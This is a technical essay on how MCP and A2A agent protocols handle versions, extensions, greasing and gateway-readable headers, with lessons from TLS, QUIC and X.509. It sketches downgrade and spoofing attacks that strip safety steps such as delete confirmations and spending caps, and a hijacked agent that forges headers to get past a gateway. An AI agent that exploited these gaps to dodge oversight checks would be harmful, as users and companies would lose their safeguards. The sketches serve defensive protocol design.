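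A defined error lets the client tell an unsupported version from a broken connection, which browsers could not do before POODLE. Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, set up MCP servers that advertised only a fictitious version, 2099-01-01. The official Python client refused them within about four milliseconds under both the old rule and the new one, and the error named the unsupported version.

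### Software that speaks both

The two rules are incompatible, so whether a connection works depends on what each side supports:

| | Server: old revisions only | Server: new revision only | Server: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client: old revisions only** | Works | Fails | Works, on an old revision |
| **Client: new revision only** | Fails | Works | Works, on the new revision |
| **Client: both** | Works, on an old revision | Works, on the new revision | Works, on the new revision |

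A client that supports both has to find out which kind of server it has reached. Old servers predate error −32022, so they may respond to a new-style request with any error or not at all. The client therefore treats any error it doesn't recognise as a sign of an old server and falls back to `initialize`. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the guide to the official PHP SDK, says the SDK's client also falls back if no answer arrives in time. But it gives up after a redirect or a refused login, which leaves fewer chances for a mistaken fallback.

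Before the POODLE attack, browsers also fell back to an older protocol version after an unexplained failure. The risk is smaller for remote MCP servers that use HTTPS, because an outsider can't forge the server's reply. But an outsider may still be able to delay or block the first request, and a company's own gateway can cause a fallback by accident. Developers who use the PHP SDK can turn the fallback off. The project's testing tool, MCP Inspector, doesn't try the new revision unless the user changes a setting, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation.

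### A2A's version header

An A2A agent lists its protocol versions in its Agent Card, but the `A2A-Version` header of each request determines which version is used. A server must reject a request whose version it doesn't support. Varshney gave an A2A client a card that listed version 99.0.0. The client accepted the card and sent its own version in the header, and the server, which actually used version 1.0, completed the task. This behaviour follows the specification, which treats the version on the card as only a description, but it means a client may not discover a real incompatibility until it sends its first task.

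Clients built for version 0.3 don't send the version header, so a server treats a request without it as version 0.3. A gateway that strips unfamiliar headers can therefore make a version 1.0 request look like a version 0.3 request. For now, this would probably cause an error rather than a silent downgrade, because version 1.0 renamed the methods and a server applying the 0.3 rules wouldn't recognise the new names.

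*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* reports tests of clients on versions 0.3 and 1.0 with three kinds of server: a 0.3 server, a 1.0 server, and a 1.0 server with support for 0.3 switched on. Only one of the six combinations failed, because the 0.3 client couldn't read the Agent Card of a 1.0 server without 0.3 support, which is off by default. The 1.0 client automatically translated its messages for the 0.3 server, so a user may not notice that an exchange lacks protections added in version 1.0.

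### What the Censys scan measured

MCP's old rule also makes it hard to interpret the April 2026 scan by Censys, which recorded the version that each of 12,520 services returned:

| Version returned | Services | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | 1,034 | 8.3% |
| 2025-03-26 | 11,189 | 89.4% |
| 2025-06-18 | 131 | 1.0% |
| 2025-11-25 | 88 | 0.7% |
| Empty or non-standard | 78 | 0.6% |

Censys concluded that most services had standardised on 2025-03-26, which it described as the latest version, although two later revisions were already out. The result may also reflect the version Censys's probe requested more than the versions the servers supported. A server that supports all four revisions has to return whichever one the probe requests, whether that is 2025-03-26 or 2025-11-25.

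Neither Censys's report nor the release note announcing the scanner (Censys, 2026) specifies which version the probe requested. The probe probably requested 2025-03-26. Censys believed this was the newest version, and under the specification, clients should request the newest version they support.

The figures also suggest that the probe didn't ask for a revision later than 2025-03-26. A server following the rules would then have returned 2025-03-26 only if it didn't support the later one. The March revision was current for 12 weeks and its successor for 23, so it's hard to believe that the March revision was the latest supported by nine in ten public servers, and its successor the latest supported by only one in a hundred.

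Server logs provide weaker evidence. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports MCP probes from 49 addresses in two weeks of logs from a small web host. The published example of a probe requests protocol version 2025-03-26. Santander Pelaez doesn't identify who sent the probes, so the example shows only that at least one scanner was still requesting that version in mid-2026.

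If Censys's probe also requested the March 2025 revision, the 89.4% is the share of services that accept that revision, whatever else they support. The share that supported a later revision could then be anywhere from about 2% to 91%. The scan is more informative about the oldest servers, since the 8.3% that returned 2024-11-05 apparently could not use the March revision.

A better probe would ask for a version that doesn't exist. A server that follows the old rule's recommendation then replies with its newest version, as servers built with the PHP SDK do for the revisions that use `initialize`. For servers on the July revision, a scanner can send `server/discover` and get the full list of versions they support.

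### How a client loses a confirmation step

Imagine that a 2027 revision of MCP requires servers to get the user's confirmation before running any tool that deletes data, and that earlier revisions don't. An assistant and a company drive both support the new revision. To work with older software, they also support the one from November 2025. The confirmation step could disappear as follows:

1. The client sends `server/discover`, marked with the 2027 revision.
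2. A gateway between them doesn't recognise that revision and returns a plain "400 Bad Request".
3. The client doesn't recognise this as an error from a new server, so it treats the server as old and sends `initialize` with the version 2025-11-25.
4. The gateway lets this message through, and the server has to accept the version because it supports it.
5. The client calls `delete_files`, and the server deletes the files without asking.

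The client and server have both followed the specification, and the user sees only that the job is done. The loss can also continue after the fault has ended, because MCP recommends that clients remember whether a server is old and lets them keep this record across restarts. Clients check again only if the old revision stops working, which may never happen.

A client can also choose an older revision deliberately, because the July rule lets it pick any version that both sides support for each request. If the drive also accepts the July 2026 revision, a developer who finds confirmations annoying could use that revision only for deletion requests and the 2027 revision for everything else.

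Attackers may be able to cause a similar loss in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which agents can use as an extension to A2A. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes an attacker who answers a shopping agent's search for a merchant with a false Agent Card. The card identifies AP2 by a web address that differs from the real one by one character, and the attacker's server supports only version 0.1. If the agent compares the addresses loosely, it accepts the card and loses the defences that version 0.2 introduced against replayed messages. Later signature checks still pass, because the attacker makes the switch before there is anything to sign.

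### What it costs to prevent downgrades

The simplest remedy is a minimum version, below which a client or server refuses to connect. It works even if only one end enforces it. More than 10% of the websites in one survey still supported SSL 3.0 in late 2017, but this no longer endangered people whose browsers refused it. A minimum version causes more disruption when more clients or servers support only the versions it rules out. Browser makers could drop SSL 3.0 with very little disruption, but Sullivan estimated that dropping TLS 1.0 at that time would have locked out around 10% of users.

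*New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) sets a minimum version for protocols that aren't yet in use, because they have no existing users to cut off. For MCP, the Censys figures suggest that refusing versions older than the March 2025 revision would have cut off at least 8% of public services in April. Nobody has published the data needed to estimate the disruption from making July 2026 the minimum. A task also fails if any server it needs is too old, so if 10% of servers are too old, about 27% of tasks that need three independent servers will fail.

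Signing the list of versions causes far fewer connections to fail. It prevents an attacker from deleting entries to force a particular version. In *DCeption* (2026), researchers carried out this attack on an electric car and its charger. Both devices supported two versions of the charging protocol, and the car preferred one called DIN. The researchers removed DIN from the car's unsigned list in transit, so the devices used the other version. This was an upgrade, but an attacker could force a downgrade in the same way. According to *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026), TLS 1.3 already protects its negotiation against such changes.

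Signing the list doesn't help if the server really is old or the client prefers the old version, because nobody has tampered with the list, so the signature check passes and the connection goes ahead. It also wouldn't have saved the files in the example above, because the gateway returned an error before the client received a list. A marker like SCSV would have helped by letting the server detect the unnecessary fallback and refuse the connection. Users behind that gateway would then have had no connection until its owner fixed it.

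As with HSTS, a client can also remember that a server has offered a protection and react if the server later stops offering it. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes this for MCP, using signed credentials that state what a server can do. The client warns the user if a server that once presented valid credentials stops doing so. If a server has never had credentials, the client can warn the user, ask for confirmation or refuse to connect. Refusing would initially cut off almost every server, but warning or asking for confirmation leaves the first connection exposed.

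Remembering that a website supports TLS 1.3 can also cause false alarms. Lee and Kim found that 16.7% of websites with TLS 1.3 offered it inconsistently, for example because they used several hosting platforms with different versions. A client that insisted on TLS 1.3 after seeing it once would sometimes reject these sites even without an attack.

**Refusing only the dangerous action disrupts users less than refusing the whole connection.** The company drive could let older clients list and read files but reject `delete_files` unless the request uses the 2027 revision. Each request now includes its version, so the server can decide call by call. Users of old clients would lose only the ability to delete files, and the error message could tell them to upgrade. Developers also couldn't avoid confirmations by choosing an old revision. This requires an upgraded server, so with an old server the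 client has to refuse to make the call.

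## Extension points and greasing

Under version negotiation, the company drive can require a confirmation step only after a new revision of MCP defines one, and the next revision is due in March 2027. An extension can add a feature sooner, because two parties that both support it can use it without waiting for everyone else. MCP and A2A both have extension points for this purpose. These extension points will stay usable only if software handles unfamiliar extensions correctly, and most installed agent software has probably received very few. Greasing is the practice of regularly sending meaningless values to test that handling in advance.

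### Extensions in MCP

An MCP extension's identifier starts with a reversed domain name, as in `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks`. The owner of example.com can publish `com.example/spending-cap` without asking anyone or colliding with another company's extension. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* reserves the prefix `io.modelcontextprotocol` for official extensions. In early December 2026 it listed six official repositories, including ones for authorisation, long-running tasks and interactive interfaces.

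The client sends a map of the extensions it supports with every request:

```json
{
  "capabilities": {
    "extensions": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {},
      "com.example/spending-cap": { "currencies": ["EUR"] }
    }
  }
}
```

Each identifier points to that extension's settings, and empty braces mean that it has none. The server lists its own extensions when the client sends `server/discover`. If only one side supports an extension, Model Context Protocol requires that side to fall back to the core protocol or reject the request. For example, if the flight agent supports spending caps and the airline's server doesn't, the rule allows the agent to book without the cap or refuse to book. Each extension's specification should define which behavior applies.

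A server can also require an extension by returning error −32021 to clients that haven't declared it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Extensions*, the guide to the official Python SDK. The same SDK lets an extension inspect each tool call before it runs and block it if necessary. A developer could use this to add a spending check or an audit log without rewriting any tools.

MCP extensions are off until a developer turns them on, and SDK maintainers don't have to support any of them. Clients on older MCP revisions don't see a Python server's extensions, because the old handshake has no place to list them. A client that falls back to an older revision can therefore lose a safety extension even though its developer and the server's developer both installed it.

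*Extensions* (Alexander, 2025), the proposal behind this framework, gave extensions their own versions so they could change without review by MCP's core maintainers, which often takes months, and required a new identifier for a breaking change. The project has since replaced part of this scheme with a lifecycle in which extensions move from Experimental to Beta and, in many cases, to Stable. Experimental and Beta extensions can still change at any time. Changes to a Stable extension now take effect only with a new revision of MCP, and even a breaking change normally keeps the old identifier.

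The new lifecycle makes a Stable extension more predictable but slower to fix. It also ties the extension's behaviour to the MCP revision in use, so a client and server that fall back to an older revision also get the older version of the extension. But a successful extension can move into the core protocol, and then it applies to every request on the new revision without either side needing to advertise it.

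### Extensions in A2A

An A2A agent lists its extensions in its Agent Card. Each extension has a web address as its identifier, which should include a version number. A separate field shows whether the extension is required. To use an extension, the client puts the extension's address in the `A2A-Extensions` header of a request. A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* says the agent should reply with the same header, listing the extensions it has activated.

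Anyone can define an extension, and some extensions already carry safety limits. In an example from AP2, the payments extension, a shopper asks for red shoes in a message that also requires the purchase to be refundable and sets an expiry time. A merchant's agent that doesn't support AP2 has no reason to look for either condition.

Activation can also fail because of a mismatched header name. The documentation of ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, calls the header `X-A2A-Extensions`, while A2A 1.0 calls it `A2A-Extensions`. An agent that looks only for the A2A 1.0 name would leave the extension off without reporting an error.

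If an agent marks an extension as required, the client must follow it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the agent to return an error to a client that doesn't declare support for the extension. Earlier documentation from the A2A project gave the example of an agent that accepts only signed messages.

**A2A has no equivalent flag for the client.** If the client requests an extension that the agent doesn't support, the agent should ignore the extension and process the request anyway, unless its own Agent Card marks the extension as required. Suppose a travel assistant uses an extension to send a €400 spending cap to a flight agent that doesn't support it. The reply will omit the extension from its list of active extensions, but by default A2A's `SendMessage` doesn't return until the task has finished or needs input. The assistant may learn that the cap was ignored only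 after the flight agent has bought the ticket. To avoid this, the assistant has to check the Agent Card before it sends the task.

### What kept email and HTTP header fields usable

New header fields work in email and HTTP partly because ordinary features use header fields too. Thomson and Pauly point out that email needs them even for basic delivery, so developers can't put off writing the code that reads them, and everyday mail tests the code that later additions will rely on. The design isn't especially good, and engineers are still trying to tidy up the syntax of HTTP header fields.

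MCP's July 2026 revision has part of this advantage, because a server can't work unless it reads `_meta`, the field that holds each request's version and capabilities. But a simple server can run for years without reading the `extensions` map inside that field. If popular clients all send the same few official identifiers, a server that fails on any other identifier will appear to work. TLS's list of signature methods had this problem.

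Thomson and Pauly also recommend having few extension points, so that each gets more use. A2A has many. Extensions can add data to the Agent Card, messages and the artifacts a task produces, and can define new methods. The payments extension may keep some of these points in regular use, but that won't test whether software can handle a new kind of data in an artifact.

### How greasing works

Chromium developer David Benjamin proposed greasing for Chrome in September 2016. In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, Benjamin (2016) explained that a server that rejects unknown values still works with every existing browser, so the mistake can spread unnoticed. Greasing makes the mistake visible while the server is still new. The IETF published the rules for TLS in RFC 8701, *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*.

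RFC 8701 reserves values that will never have a meaning. For encryption methods, for example, there are sixteen, which run from `0x0A0A` and `0x1A1A` up to `0xFAFA`. A greased TLS connection works like this:

1. The client adds one or more reserved values to the lists in its opening message. It may also add a meaningless extension of any length.
2. A correct server ignores these values and chooses from the real ones.
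3. A faulty server crashes, disconnects or never replies. If its developer tests it with a greasing browser, the fault appears before the server has any users.
4. A different kind of faulty server chooses one of the reserved values. The client MUST then end the connection. This takes no extra code, because a client already has to reject any choice it doesn't recognise.

Servers can grease the lists that they send to clients in the same way.

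The sixteen values follow an obvious pattern, so a developer could write code that ignores only those values and still fails on real new ones. Thomson and Pauly say greasing relies on such code being at least as much work to write as code that ignores all unknown values. They add that random or unevenly spaced values may discourage developers from writing it.

### How quickly greasing exposes a fault

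Suppose a client adds a grease value to a fraction *g* of its requests, chosen at random, and a server fails whenever it receives one. The chance that the fault stays hidden for *N* requests is (1 − *g*)ᴺ. If 1% of requests carry grease, the chance that it stays hidden for 100 requests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

| Requests with a grease value | Fault still hidden after 10 requests | After 100 | After 1,000 |
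|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |

If clients grease 1% of requests, a fault in a busy server shows up almost immediately, but a developer who tries a new server 50 times before launch still has a 61% chance of missing it. Test tools should therefore grease every request, even if ordinary clients do so rarely.

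Greasing also causes some failures. If 1% of servers are faulty and receive a typical share of the traffic, greasing 1% of requests breaks one request in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a web page, which the browser can reload. In MCP, a client that repeats a failed payment may pay twice, so it would be safer to grease only requests that change nothing, such as `tools/list`.

The formula gives the chance that no failure occurs, which is lower than the chance that nobody notices one. A single failure in 100 requests looks like an ordinary network problem. If the client automatically retries without the grease value, the user sees only a short delay and the server's developer may see nothing. Thomson and Pauly therefore want clients to detect and report such errors, and suggest disabling automatic recovery during development.

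### What greasing has found

The published evidence on greasing is thin. Thomson and Pauly say that greasing has revealed problems in some cases with TLS, but that nobody has proved its value more generally. They mention that QUIC has also adopted it, but give no results.

Chrome has also tried greasing HTTP/2, the predecessor of HTTP/3. *HTTP/2 GREASE experiment results*, Bence Béky's September 2020 post to a W3C mailing list, reports that Chrome users were running into a live service that couldn't tolerate the grease values. Béky asked developers at Slack, the workplace chat company, to get in touch. The experiments tested only servers. The one client fault Béky knew of was in very old versions of OkHttp, a library that apps use to make web requests, but he couldn't say how many people still used them.

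Greasing wouldn't have exposed most of the servers that later failed when browsers added post-quantum encryption, because a short grease value hardly lengthens the browser's opening message. This fits Thomson and Pauly's main criticism that greasing only imitates real use and tests a small part of what an extension needs. Greasing can show that a server ignores an unknown spending cap, but not that any server would enforce a real one.

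Some of the origin servers that Cloudflare tested may also have disconnected when they received an unfamiliar key, the kind of fault greasing is meant to find. Browsers reach most of these servers through Cloudflare, which opens its own connection to the origin, so the browsers' grease values may never have reached them. Agent gateways could also keep grease values from reaching servers. If a gateway answers the client and writes a new request to the server, the client's grease values test only the gateway. To test the server as well, the gateway has to pass the values on or add its own.

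### Greasing for MCP and A2A

Greasing doesn't appear in the MCP or A2A rules on versions and extensions, or in the Python SDK's guide to extensions. The scheme sketched below comes from neither project, though another SDK may already do something similar.

Neither MCP nor A2A would need new syntax for greasing. MCP identifiers are based on domain names, and the internet's naming rules reserve the ending `.invalid` for names that must never exist. A client could therefore make up an identifier, such as `invalid.k7q2/p41`, that will never belong to a real extension. A2A could use web addresses that end in `.invalid`.

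| What the sender adds | What a correct recipient does | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up MCP extension identifier | Ignores it | Server accepts only identifiers it knows |
| Made-up key beside MCP's `extensions` map | Ignores it | Server rejects new kinds of capability |
| MCP version `1900-01-01` | Returns error −32022 with its supported versions | Server or gateway returns some other error |
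| Made-up address in `A2A-Extensions` | Leaves it out of the reply's list | Agent repeats the whole list back |
| A2A version `99.0` | Returns the error for an unsupported version | Agent carries on anyway |
| Made-up optional extension in an Agent Card | Ignores it | Client rejects the whole card |

If an MCP client had occasionally requested the made-up version 1900-01-01, it would have received the gateway's misleading error long before 2027. That would have revealed the problem that caused `delete_files` to run without confirmation. A correct server also refuses such a request, so the client must retry with a real version. If 1% of requests need a retry and each retry takes 50 milliseconds, the average added delay is half a millisecond per request.

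**The most useful test for safety may be whether an agent repeats extensions it doesn't recognize.** If a client lists a spending cap in its `A2A-Extensions` header, an A2A agent that copies the header into its reply would appear to support the cap, much like the middleboxes that echoed Multipath TCP's option. The client can detect this by adding a made-up extension address to the header. If the reply includes that address, the client knows it can't trust the rest of the list.

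A client could also switch off elements that aren't critical to see whether the other side still works, as Thomson and Pauly suggest. A test server for MCP could leave the labels off a tool and check whether the host still asks the user before calling it, since under MCP's rules clients should treat an unlabelled tool as destructive.

At least one independent library, FastestMCP, already seems to tolerate unknown data. According to its *Protocol Extensions*, it checks only the extension settings it uses and leaves the others alone. But some gateways reject unknown extensions on purpose. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes an A2A gateway that lets them through by default but can also remove them or reject the whole request. A client that greased its requests would stop working for any company that had chosen to reject unknown extensions, and a bug report wouldn't help because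 the gateway would be working as configured.

Grease values should also stay out of any text that the host passes to the model, such as tool descriptions. Unlike TLS software, which can discard a meaningless number, a model might interpret the text as if it meant something.

### Features that recipients must not ignore

Greasing tests whether software ignores fields it doesn't recognize. Ignoring them is fine for a tracing identifier or a signature on an Agent Card, but a spending cap needs a must-understand rule, which requires a server to reject the request if it doesn't recognize the cap. A server that skips every unknown field will pass ordinary grease tests and still sell a €900 ticket that exceeds the cap.

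The established remedy is to mark some elements as critical. X.509, the certificate format that HTTPS websites use, has had this feature since the 1990s. Every extension in a certificate is marked critical or non-critical. Software must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical extension, but it may skip a non-critical one it doesn't recognise.

A critical flag has to be in the protocol from the start. If MCP's maintainers added one in 2027, servers from 2026 would probably skip the flag along with the cap. However, older software already refuses some kinds of unfamiliar element, and designers can use these for features that must not be ignored:

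| Where the new element goes | What a recipient that doesn't know it does |
|---|---|
| Extension in an MCP client's capabilities | Server ignores it |
| Extension that an MCP server insists on | Client doesn't declare it, so the server refuses |
| New type of result from an MCP server | Client rejects the result |
| New MCP request method | Server returns "method not found" |
| Extension that an A2A client requests | Agent ignores it |
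| Extension that an A2A agent marks as required | Client doesn't activate it, so the agent refuses |

A spending cap could therefore go into a new method, such as `com.example/buy-with-cap`. An old server wouldn't recognise the method, so it would sell nothing. An experimental HTTP extension used the same idea in 2000, adding the prefix `M-` to method names so that older servers would refuse the request, but it was little used.

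An airline could get a similar result without an extension by offering a tool called `book_flight_capped`, with the highest acceptable price as a required input. The model would normally fill in that price, so the host would have to check it against what the traveller agreed to. In both cases the airline's server still has to compare the fare with the cap. The new name only ensures that a server that doesn't support caps won't accept the booking.

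### How critical flags fail

Critical flags often go unused because they lock out users of older software. X.509's name constraints extension limits a certificate authority to certain domains. The standard requires this extension to be marked critical, since software that ignores it would accept the authority's certificates for any website. But some widely used software, including older Apple systems, didn't support name constraints and would have rejected certificates with the flag. The industry's rules therefore let certificate authorities omit the flag until support was widespread. In the meantime, users of the older software could reach the websites but didn't get the protection.

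A2A advises developers to mark an extension as required only if it is fundamental to an agent's function or security, such as message signing, because a required extension shuts out every client that doesn't support it. This advice is sensible, but it means that most clients will rarely encounter a required extension, and their code for handling one may go untested for years.

Mistakes in that code are also hard to notice. A server that wrongly ignores a critical flag still completes the booking, so it looks more reliable than a competitor that correctly refuses. Wrongly rejecting an unknown value is easier to catch because it causes a failure that somebody complains about.

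**Gateways can remove the flag as well.** Affinidi's gateway can silently strip a chosen extension from a request. If an agent requires signed messages and the gateway removes the client's declaration of support, the agent refuses the request and nobody is harmed. But if the gateway removes a client's request for a spending cap, the agent receives what looks like an ordinary order and fills it. A client can protect itself only by getting proof, before the purchase goes ahead, that the agent has accepted the cap.

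X.509 avoids this problem because the authority's signature covers the whole certificate, including its flags. A signature over an agent's request could protect a cap in the same way if the server refuses unsigned requests. A company that wants its gateway to edit requests would have to let the gateway re-sign them, and the server would have to trust the gateway to keep the cap.

Critical flags could have grease values of their own. A client would occasionally mark a made-up extension as critical in a harmless request, such as one that lists tools. A correct server would refuse the request, and the client would repeat it without the flag. If the client received the list anyway, it would know that either the server ignores critical flags or a gateway strips them, and it could withhold any payment that depends on a critical flag. The test would work even if nobody had yet used the flag for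 a real feature.

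## Encrypting metadata, and what it costs oversight

A gateway must read and rewrite a request to strip a spending cap from it, and encryption can prevent that. Encryption also helps keep a protocol easy to change, because intermediaries can't come to depend on fields they can't read. But companies install agent gateways to see and control what their agents do. In July 2026 MCP's maintainers made this easier by requiring clients to put the name of each tool in a header that gateways can read.

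### How visible fields become fixed

Trammell and Kuehlewind (2019), in *The Wire Image of a Network Protocol*, use the term *wire image* for everything an outside observer can see of a protocol's messages, including unencrypted fields and the size and timing of packets. In their experience, devices along the route eventually use every part of the wire image, making it difficult or impossible to change.

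Firewalls came to depend on TCP in this way. A TCP connection begins and ends with unencrypted messages that TCP's designers meant mainly for the two computers involved. *Transport Protocol Path Signals* (Hardie, 2019) describes how firewalls use them too. When a computer inside a company opens a connection, the firewall starts letting replies in, and stops when it detects the closing messages. If engineers changed the opening messages, the firewall would block the replies, even if its maker didn't object to the change.

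Encrypting these messages prevents the dependence, but the firewall still needs a rule for how long to let replies in. Hardie reports that firewalls tend to stop tracking such connections sooner, so programs have to send extra packets to keep them open.

Designers can also leave a field readable but protect it against tampering. The sender adds a cryptographic check, and the receiver discards the packet if anyone has altered the field on the way. Such a check would have exposed the middleboxes that rewrote TCP's sequence numbers in Honda's tests. But a firewall can still depend on a field it can only read.

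### What QUIC hides and what it promises

QUIC encrypts much more than TCP does. Kühlewind and Trammell (2022), in *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol*, describe what an observer can see at each stage:

1. **First packets.** The client's packets show the QUIC version and two connection IDs, which let the two ends recognise the connection even if a network address changes. QUIC encrypts the rest with a key that anyone can work out from a published constant and one of the IDs. An observer can therefore read the TLS opening message inside, including the website's name.
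2. **Rest of the handshake.** The client and server agree on secret keys. Their packets still show the version and connection IDs, but outsiders can no longer read the contents.
3. **Connected.** Each packet shows a few flags and at most one connection ID. Encryption hides the packet numbers and acknowledgements, which TCP sends in the open.

QUIC's designers also promised to keep a few properties, called invariants, the same in every version. These invariants, listed in *Version-Independent Properties of QUIC* (Thomson, 2021), fix where the version number and connection IDs appear, and the format of the message in which a server lists the versions it supports.

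| Part of a QUIC connection | Readable in version 1? | Fixed in every version? |
|---|---|---|
| Bit that distinguishes long and short headers | Yes | Yes |
| Position of the version number in long headers | Yes | Yes |
| Position of the connection IDs | Yes | Yes |
| Second bit of the first byte, usually 1 | Yes | No |
| Website's name | Yes, unless the site hides it | No |
| Packet numbers | No | No |
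| Size and timing of packets | Yes | No |

An appendix to the IETF standard lists 17 assumptions that a future version may break, such as that the client sends the first packet or that packet numbers rise by one with each packet. A load balancer that uses only the invariants should keep working with new versions. But the list can't stop firewall programmers from relying on other visible traits, and Thomson concedes that many remain. Google's 2016 trouble with a firewall came from a visible flag.

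QUIC version 2 is an attempt to preserve QUIC's ability to change by using it. *QUIC Version 2* (Duke, 2023) describes the new version as identical to version 1 apart from trivial details. It changes the constant used to derive the first key and the codes for packet types. Its version number, `0x6b3343cf`, is taken from a hash so that devices can't assume QUIC versions count upwards from 1.

A client often doesn't know whether a server supports version 2, so it starts with version 1 and switches during the handshake. Many firewalls focus on the first packet, so they may never have to handle the new version number. A client can start with version 2 if the server indicated support on an earlier visit, but a wrong guess adds a round trip. Version 2 also gives applications no new capabilities, so site owners have little reason to turn it on. It shows that engineers can specify a new version with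 little effort, but Duke gives no measurements of how widely it is used or how networks treat it.

TLS 1.3 and post-quantum key exchange are better evidence for hiding fields. In both cases, middleboxes broke connections because engineers had changed messages the middleboxes could read.

### Encrypted server names

The website's name in the TLS opening message is one of the most useful fields still available to network operators. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides it. The site publishes an encryption key in its HTTPS record in DNS. The browser encrypts the real opening message with this key and puts it inside an outer one, which carries a name shared by many sites. An observer can tell, for example, that a user is visiting one of Cloudflare's customers, but not which one.

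Firefox and Chrome enabled ECH by default in 2023, and Cloudflare supports it for sites on its network. Since few domains publish an HTTPS record, connections to most websites still reveal the site's name. ECH also does little for users whose DNS lookups are unencrypted, because a lookup reveals the same name.

Network operators object that they use these names to block malware, restrict which sites schoolchildren can visit and obey court orders. A school can still install a filter or turn off ECH on its own laptops, but an internet provider doesn't control its customers' devices. The right amount of visibility also depends on the network. Kühlewind and Trammell note that some companies have to monitor traffic in ways that would be unacceptable elsewhere.

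Encryption doesn't stop an operator from blocking traffic it can't read. In November 2024, Russia began blocking ECH connections to Cloudflare. Its filters could recognise these connections because they all showed the same outer server name.

ECH can hide from a company which outside MCP server an employee's agent is contacting. To supervise the agent, the company would then have to monitor it on the employee's computer or route its traffic through a gateway.

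### MCP's routing headers

Before July 2026, a gateway had to open each MCP message to tell a harmless request from a dangerous one. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* explains that every request went to the same web address, with the tool's name inside the JSON body. Many rate limiters and web firewalls can't read JSON.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers. A request to delete old log files includes these two:

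```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: delete_files
```

Another header gives the MCP revision, and the JSON body follows. A gateway still has to decrypt the connection, because HTTPS encrypts headers as well as bodies, but it doesn't have to parse the JSON.

A server can also ask clients to copy some of a tool's inputs into headers. If a database tool marks its `region` input, for example, the client adds a header such as `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`. This works for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not for lists. A gateway that reads only headers can detect a call to `delete_files` but can't identify the files it would delete, because the tool's `paths` input is a list.

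**The headers let companies enforce rules with equipment they already own.** In *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, Körbächer (2026) imagines a security team that wants to allow each customer at most ten `execute_sql` calls a minute, and none from test machines in a certain region. Under older revisions, a gateway had to extract the tool's name and the region from each message, and Körbächer says that in most cases nobody wrote such rules. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers, all major load balancers and 9 of 11 popular rate limiters can route on them.

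This also gives companies a way to add a safety feature late. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, its owner can block `delete_files` at the gateway without waiting for the maker of the agent or the company drive to change anything. The block covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so it normally doesn't cover a server program on the user's own machine, which communicates with the client directly, without HTTP.

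The headers identify the action but omit other information a supervisor needs. Tigera, which sells a gateway, points out that they don't establish who is calling or whether the call is permitted, and that somebody still has to record the call. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that gateways must check every request, instead of only the start of a session, because sessions are gone. Kale also warns about the identifiers that servers now use in place of sessions, such as the one for a shopping basket. If an attacker gets another user's identifier, a call that uses it can have the same method and tool name as a legitimate one.

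### When the headers and the body disagree

Without a further check, an agent could put `search` in the header and `delete_files` in the body. The gateway would allow the request as a search, and the server would delete the files. MCP therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the header and reject a mismatch with error −32020.

The server must return the same error if a required header is missing. This is safe but inconvenient because, as Zuplo notes, a proxy that strips unfamiliar headers will make a correct client's requests fail.

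The comparison protects the company only if the server performs it. A hijacked agent could send stolen data to an attacker's server, which the attacker could set up to accept false headers. Tigera recommends that gateways use the headers to refuse requests quickly, but read the body before they allow anything sensitive. This is sound advice, although the gateway then saves no work on the requests that matter most for safety.

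MCP's documents differ on how far to trust the headers. The release announcement says that gateways can authorise requests directly from the headers. The original proposal says that gateways MUST NOT trust inputs copied into headers when making security-sensitive decisions, because a language model or a malicious client may have influenced them. For example, a gateway that receives a customer's identifier in a header must separately check that the caller may act for that customer.

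Servers on older revisions don't compare headers with bodies, so a client could choose an old revision and add false headers. MCP recommends that gateways enforcing policy by header reject these requests. As an alternative, Körbächer suggests sending them to a gateway that reads bodies.

The gateway's version check is easy to misconfigure. In a sample configuration that Körbächer published, the gateway checks the version only if a request has a header naming a European region. An old client doesn't send that header, so its request skips the check and goes to the default server. Körbächer's checklist separately advises checking the version of all traffic, which would close the gap.

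### Changes that could break gateways

Gateway programmers have every reason to use the new headers. Trammell and Kuehlewind observe that network equipment tends to get the information it needs in the simplest way available, and reading a header is much simpler than parsing JSON. As more companies write rules for these headers, several later changes to MCP become riskier:

| Later change | What could go wrong at the gateway |
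|---|---|
| New revision of MCP | A rule that accepts only `2026-07-28` blocks it |
| New method, such as one for capped purchases | Rules for `tools/call` don't cover it |
| Several tool calls in one message | One `Mcp-Name` header can't name them all |
| New transport, such as WebSockets | Individual messages have no HTTP headers |

The first problem could arise within months. The rule in Körbächer's sample accepts only requests whose version is exactly 2026-07-28. Körbächer presents it as an illustration, but a company that copied it would block requests that use the revision due in March 2027. Unlike a server's error, the gateway's might not list the versions it accepts, so the client might never learn that the July revision still worked.

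The second problem directly affects purchase caps, a safety feature. A client might send a capped purchase as a new method so that old servers refuse it. A gateway that blocks unfamiliar methods will then refuse it too, even if the airline's server supports caps. A gateway that allows unfamiliar methods might let the purchase bypass the company's existing limits on `tools/call`.

MCP dropped batching in 2025, and the July revision makes it harder to bring back because its headers describe only one request. New transports are more likely to cause trouble, since AppSec Adventures' *Stateless* (2026) lists WebSockets and gRPC among MCP's planned work. MCP lets each transport choose whether to copy fields out of the body. If a WebSocket transport didn't, gateways would have to go back to parsing every message body.

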